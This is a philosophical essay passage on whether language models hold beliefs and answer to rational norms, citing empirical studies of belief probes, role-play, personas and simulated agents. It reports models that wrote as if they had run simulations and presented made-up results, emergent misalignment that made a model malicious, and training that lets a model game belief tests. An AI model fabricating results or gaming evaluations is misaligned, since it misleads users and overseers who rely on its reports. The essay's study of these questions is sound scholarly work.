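Other experiments by Filbry and colleagues had more favourable results. The researchers invented worlds containing fictional classes of protein, with made-up names and random probabilities, so no model could have learned about them in training. The models received the initial probabilities and the results of up to six laboratory tests, and had to say how probable each class now was. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, gives an exact answer. Models that had to answer at once were often far off, but models that could write out their reasoning first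 came very close.

The models' success bears on Wedgwood's argument about flukes, because a long list of separate responses to familiar evidence would be no use in a world that nobody had described before. Their success looks more like that of the boy who can multiply than that of the boy who has memorised his tables. Wedgwood could also say that making a model answer at once masks its disposition to reason well. But the prompts told the models that they had a probability problem to solve, whereas nobody tells Ann to revise her beliefs when she sees the date on her newspaper. Wedgwood needs models to notice defeaters that nobody has pointed out, and the cake experiment is not encouraging, even though the researchers did point one out.

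Training can also make the evidence hard to interpret. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a small model to accept any statement in a marked part of its prompt. After training on about 10,000 false statements, the model acted on new ones without mentioning their source in 86% of its answers to simple questions, up from 9% before training. They then directly rewarded the model for acting on a statement without citing the prompt. They warn that this reward makes the measure less trustworthy, because a model may learn to score well on a test of belief without coming to believe anything.

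The same could happen with defeaters. If a developer rewarded a model for changing its mind whenever a tester objected, seeing it do so in a test would tell us very little. The fact that training produced a disposition doesn't make it an accident, just as it doesn't for Ann's attention to dates. The verdict depends on whether the training produced a general ability that extends to new kinds of defeater or only a habit of giving way to testers. If we knew this, Wedgwood's view would settle the matter except in borderline cases, because he doesn't say how close to the rational pattern a thinker has to come.

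### If the norms only have to apply

On Zangwill's view, good or bad reasoning can't show whether a model has beliefs. An incoherent chatbot might be a believer that constantly breaks its requirements. A pocket calculator never contradicts itself, but that doesn't make it a believer. We would first have to find out whether the chatbot has states with the non-normative nature of belief, and Zangwill doesn't say what that nature is. So the consequential reading doesn't by itself settle whether a chatbot has beliefs. Neither does the strong form that he abandoned, which implies that a chatbot has beliefs if it is under the right requirements, but not how to tell whether it is under them.

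A defender of the consequential reading could borrow an account of belief from elsewhere. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply several such accounts to language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with files for storing observations, goals and plans. Their main examples are agents in a simulated town called Smallville. The program records what each agent observes and uses the language model to select relevant memories and plan the agent's day. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and included their suggestions in its plans.

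According to dispositionalists such as Robert Stalnaker, believing a proposition consists in having a disposition to do what would probably get you the things you want, if that proposition and the rest of your beliefs were true. Interpretationists, who include Davidson and Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer makes good sense of its behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the party planner has beliefs on both accounts, because it would be hard to explain its many conversations without mentioning the party. They conclude that language agents have beliefs on every viable theory of these two kinds, except versions of dispositionalism that also require dispositions to have conscious experiences. Eric Schwitzgebel defends such a version, though on his view an agent without consciousness could still be a borderline believer.

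Interpretationism does not help Zangwill here, because it builds rationality into its account of belief from the start. Stalnaker's definition is more promising, since it contains no "ought". Zangwill could adopt it and add that anything with these dispositions is subject to rational requirements. The party planner would then violate a requirement if it believed that the party was on Tuesday evening and also planned to spend that evening out of town. But Zangwill would have to explain why having the dispositions makes something subject to the requirements. This step is easy to overlook with Ann, because almost everyone already agrees that she ought to change her mind, but there is no such agreement about a character in Smallville.

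Stalnaker's definition also applies less easily to an ordinary chatbot. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that we can often infer an animal's beliefs from its behavior because we know roughly what it wants. We are usually unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals. A chatbot that only produces text also makes no clear distinction between acting and talking, so its actions can't show that it didn't mean what it said. The party planner at least has a goal that its programmers wrote down, and it walks around a simulated town.

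### What a wrong answer shows

On the merely evaluative reading, people can praise a model's outputs or call them false, unjustified or inconsistent without implying that the model believes anything. Suppose a library's chatbot tells Ann that the library is open when it is shut. The answer is mistaken, but a misprinted notice on the door would be mistaken too, and the library would have the same reason to correct both.

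On this reading, whether the chatbot has beliefs depends on whether anything in it plays the role of belief, which for Papineau means carrying information that serves desires. The smart oven and the bakery budget are evidence that models carry information, because the trained model applied the false claim about cakes to tasks that had little in common, which it could not have done by repeating a stock phrase. Training may also count as the kind of selection that gives a state its function, since it strengthens whatever improves a model's output. But it is unclear whether a chatbot has any desires for its information to serve.

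Someone who holds the merely evaluative reading can still judge whether an AI system has beliefs, and may well conclude that language agents do. But that judgment would rest on the theory of what beliefs do, not on rational norms. A model's success or failure at reasoning well decides whether it has beliefs only on the readings that require compliance with those norms or a rational disposition.

### Model, character or conversation

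If you think the library is open and Ann thinks it is shut, neither of you is being inconsistent. Coherence requirements apply to a single thinker's attitudes, so we can't say whether a language model breaks them until we know which of its answers belong to the same thinker.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare several candidates for the thinker in an AI system. One is the model, which may be answering thousands of people at once. Another is what they call a virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. David Chalmers prefers the thread of the conversation, which can continue if the company switches to a different model halfway through. Another candidate is the persona, a stable character such as the helpful assistant that developers train most chatbots to be. Jonathan Birch denies that any thinker lasts through a conversation,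 because he thinks too little connects one step of the computation to the next.

Role-play makes it harder to tell what a model believes. A model playing Charles Darwin will affirm that light travels through an invisible aether. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) investigated whether such a model believes its lines. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of each of 15 historical figures and types, then used probes to measure whether it represented statements as true or false. On a scale where 0 is typical of statements the model represents as false and 1 is typical of those it represents as true, the characters' false beliefs moved up by only 0.05. When someone challenged these claims, the model stood by them 14% of the time.

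The researchers compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious in general. In that case, falsehoods about historical atrocities moved up by 0.28, and the model stood by the false claims in the test 56% of the time. This suggests that a model can play Darwin without adopting his beliefs, but that other kinds of training can change what it believes. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may detect something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

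It isn't always clear whether a prompt has got a model to play a role or changed what it believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. When they gave it more obviously fictional roles, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. They think the Qwen prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. A model's beliefs may also shift during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes models that represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end. This mostly affects statements about the subject of the conversation and doesn't affect general knowledge.

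How rational an AI system looks depends heavily on what we count as the thinker. If the model is the thinker, the Dutch books that Filbry and colleagues constructed across separate conversations show that it is badly incoherent. If each conversation has its own thinker, those inconsistencies are only disagreements between different thinkers, and the strongest models do well. Smolin and Wilder found something in between. They had two models reason about the same case five times, and asked for several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Decisions made after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict estimates made after another, though usually less well. So different runs of a model seem to share many but not all of their beliefs.

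Beckmann and Butlin count it in favour of personas that their beliefs and desires fit together better than those of a whole conversation. This makes sense for a follower of Davidson, who thinks coherence is part of what makes something a believer. But anyone who thinks that requirements of coherence are norms needs a way of telling thinkers apart that doesn't rely only on coherence. If a new thinker appeared every time coherence broke down, no thinker would ever break these requirements, and Ann could excuse herself by saying that someone else had believed her premises.

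Beckmann and Butlin suggest one, in reply to Birch. As a model works through a conversation, it stores the results of its computations and draws on them later. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which a model had gradually come to describe itself as conscious, and altered some of these stored results without changing the text. When asked "who are you?", the model called itself a ghost in the machine ten times out of ten before the change, and a language model every time afterwards. The steps of a conversation are connected by more than the transcript, and the connection continues even when the persona changes. This is a good reason to think that the virtual instance bears the norms, if anything does. The chatbot that told Ann the library was shut would then be answerable for inviting her to the desk, whatever character it was playing by that point.

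However, answers can be consistent without any settled belief behind them. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a version of twenty questions in which a model secretly picks an object for the player to guess. The model's answers may never contradict one another even though its internal state drifts from one object to another, because each answer only has to fit the earlier ones. Filbry and colleagues suspect that access to earlier answers also explains why models do so much better within a conversation. This consistency may satisfy an interpretationist, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks a belief is an inner state that causes the answers.

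The merely evaluative reading usually doesn't require identifying the thinker. If a library's chatbot tells Ann that the library is shut and her neighbour that it is open, the library is giving visitors inconsistent information and ought to fix it, however many thinkers are involved.

### A system that writes out its reasons

Zangwill's first-person argument was that anyone who reasons her way to eliminativism must take her conclusion to be rational. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. One might write, "Today is Sunday and the library is shut on Sundays, so I should conclude that it is shut." It would be convenient if we could argue that such a system treats its conclusion as rational, and so must have the beliefs that make the conclusion rational.

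But the argument works only for the person doing the thinking. Ann can use it because she is aware of taking her own conclusion to be rational. An observer of the chatbot has only its words. To use the argument, he would have to assume that the chatbot takes something to be rational, which already assumes that it has an attitude. Its words don't show that it thinks, just as printing "I think, therefore I am" on a mug doesn't show that the mug thinks. If a language model does think, it may be able to run the argument for itself, but we would still have only its report of the result.

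Writing out their reasoning affected the models' answers, giving much better probabilities for the invented proteins. But Filbry and colleagues also set a harder version of the problem, which they expected the models to solve by running a simulation. Models that couldn't run one identified the need for it, then wrote as though they had run it and reported made-up results. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote a real simulation and its answers were nearly as good as the ideal ones. A reader who saw only the written reasoning might not have noticed which simulations were real.

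On Zangwill's account of reasoning, Ann draws her conclusion because she sees that she ought to. Researchers could delete "I should conclude" from a model's reasoning and find that its answer changed, but this would show only that the phrase had an effect, not that the model saw what it ought to conclude. Ann's friends also have only her words and behaviour to go on when they suppose that she sees this, but she didn't learn to talk by predicting the next word in a collection of other people's reasoning. A model that did would produce the language of deliberation whether or not it ever recognised a reason.
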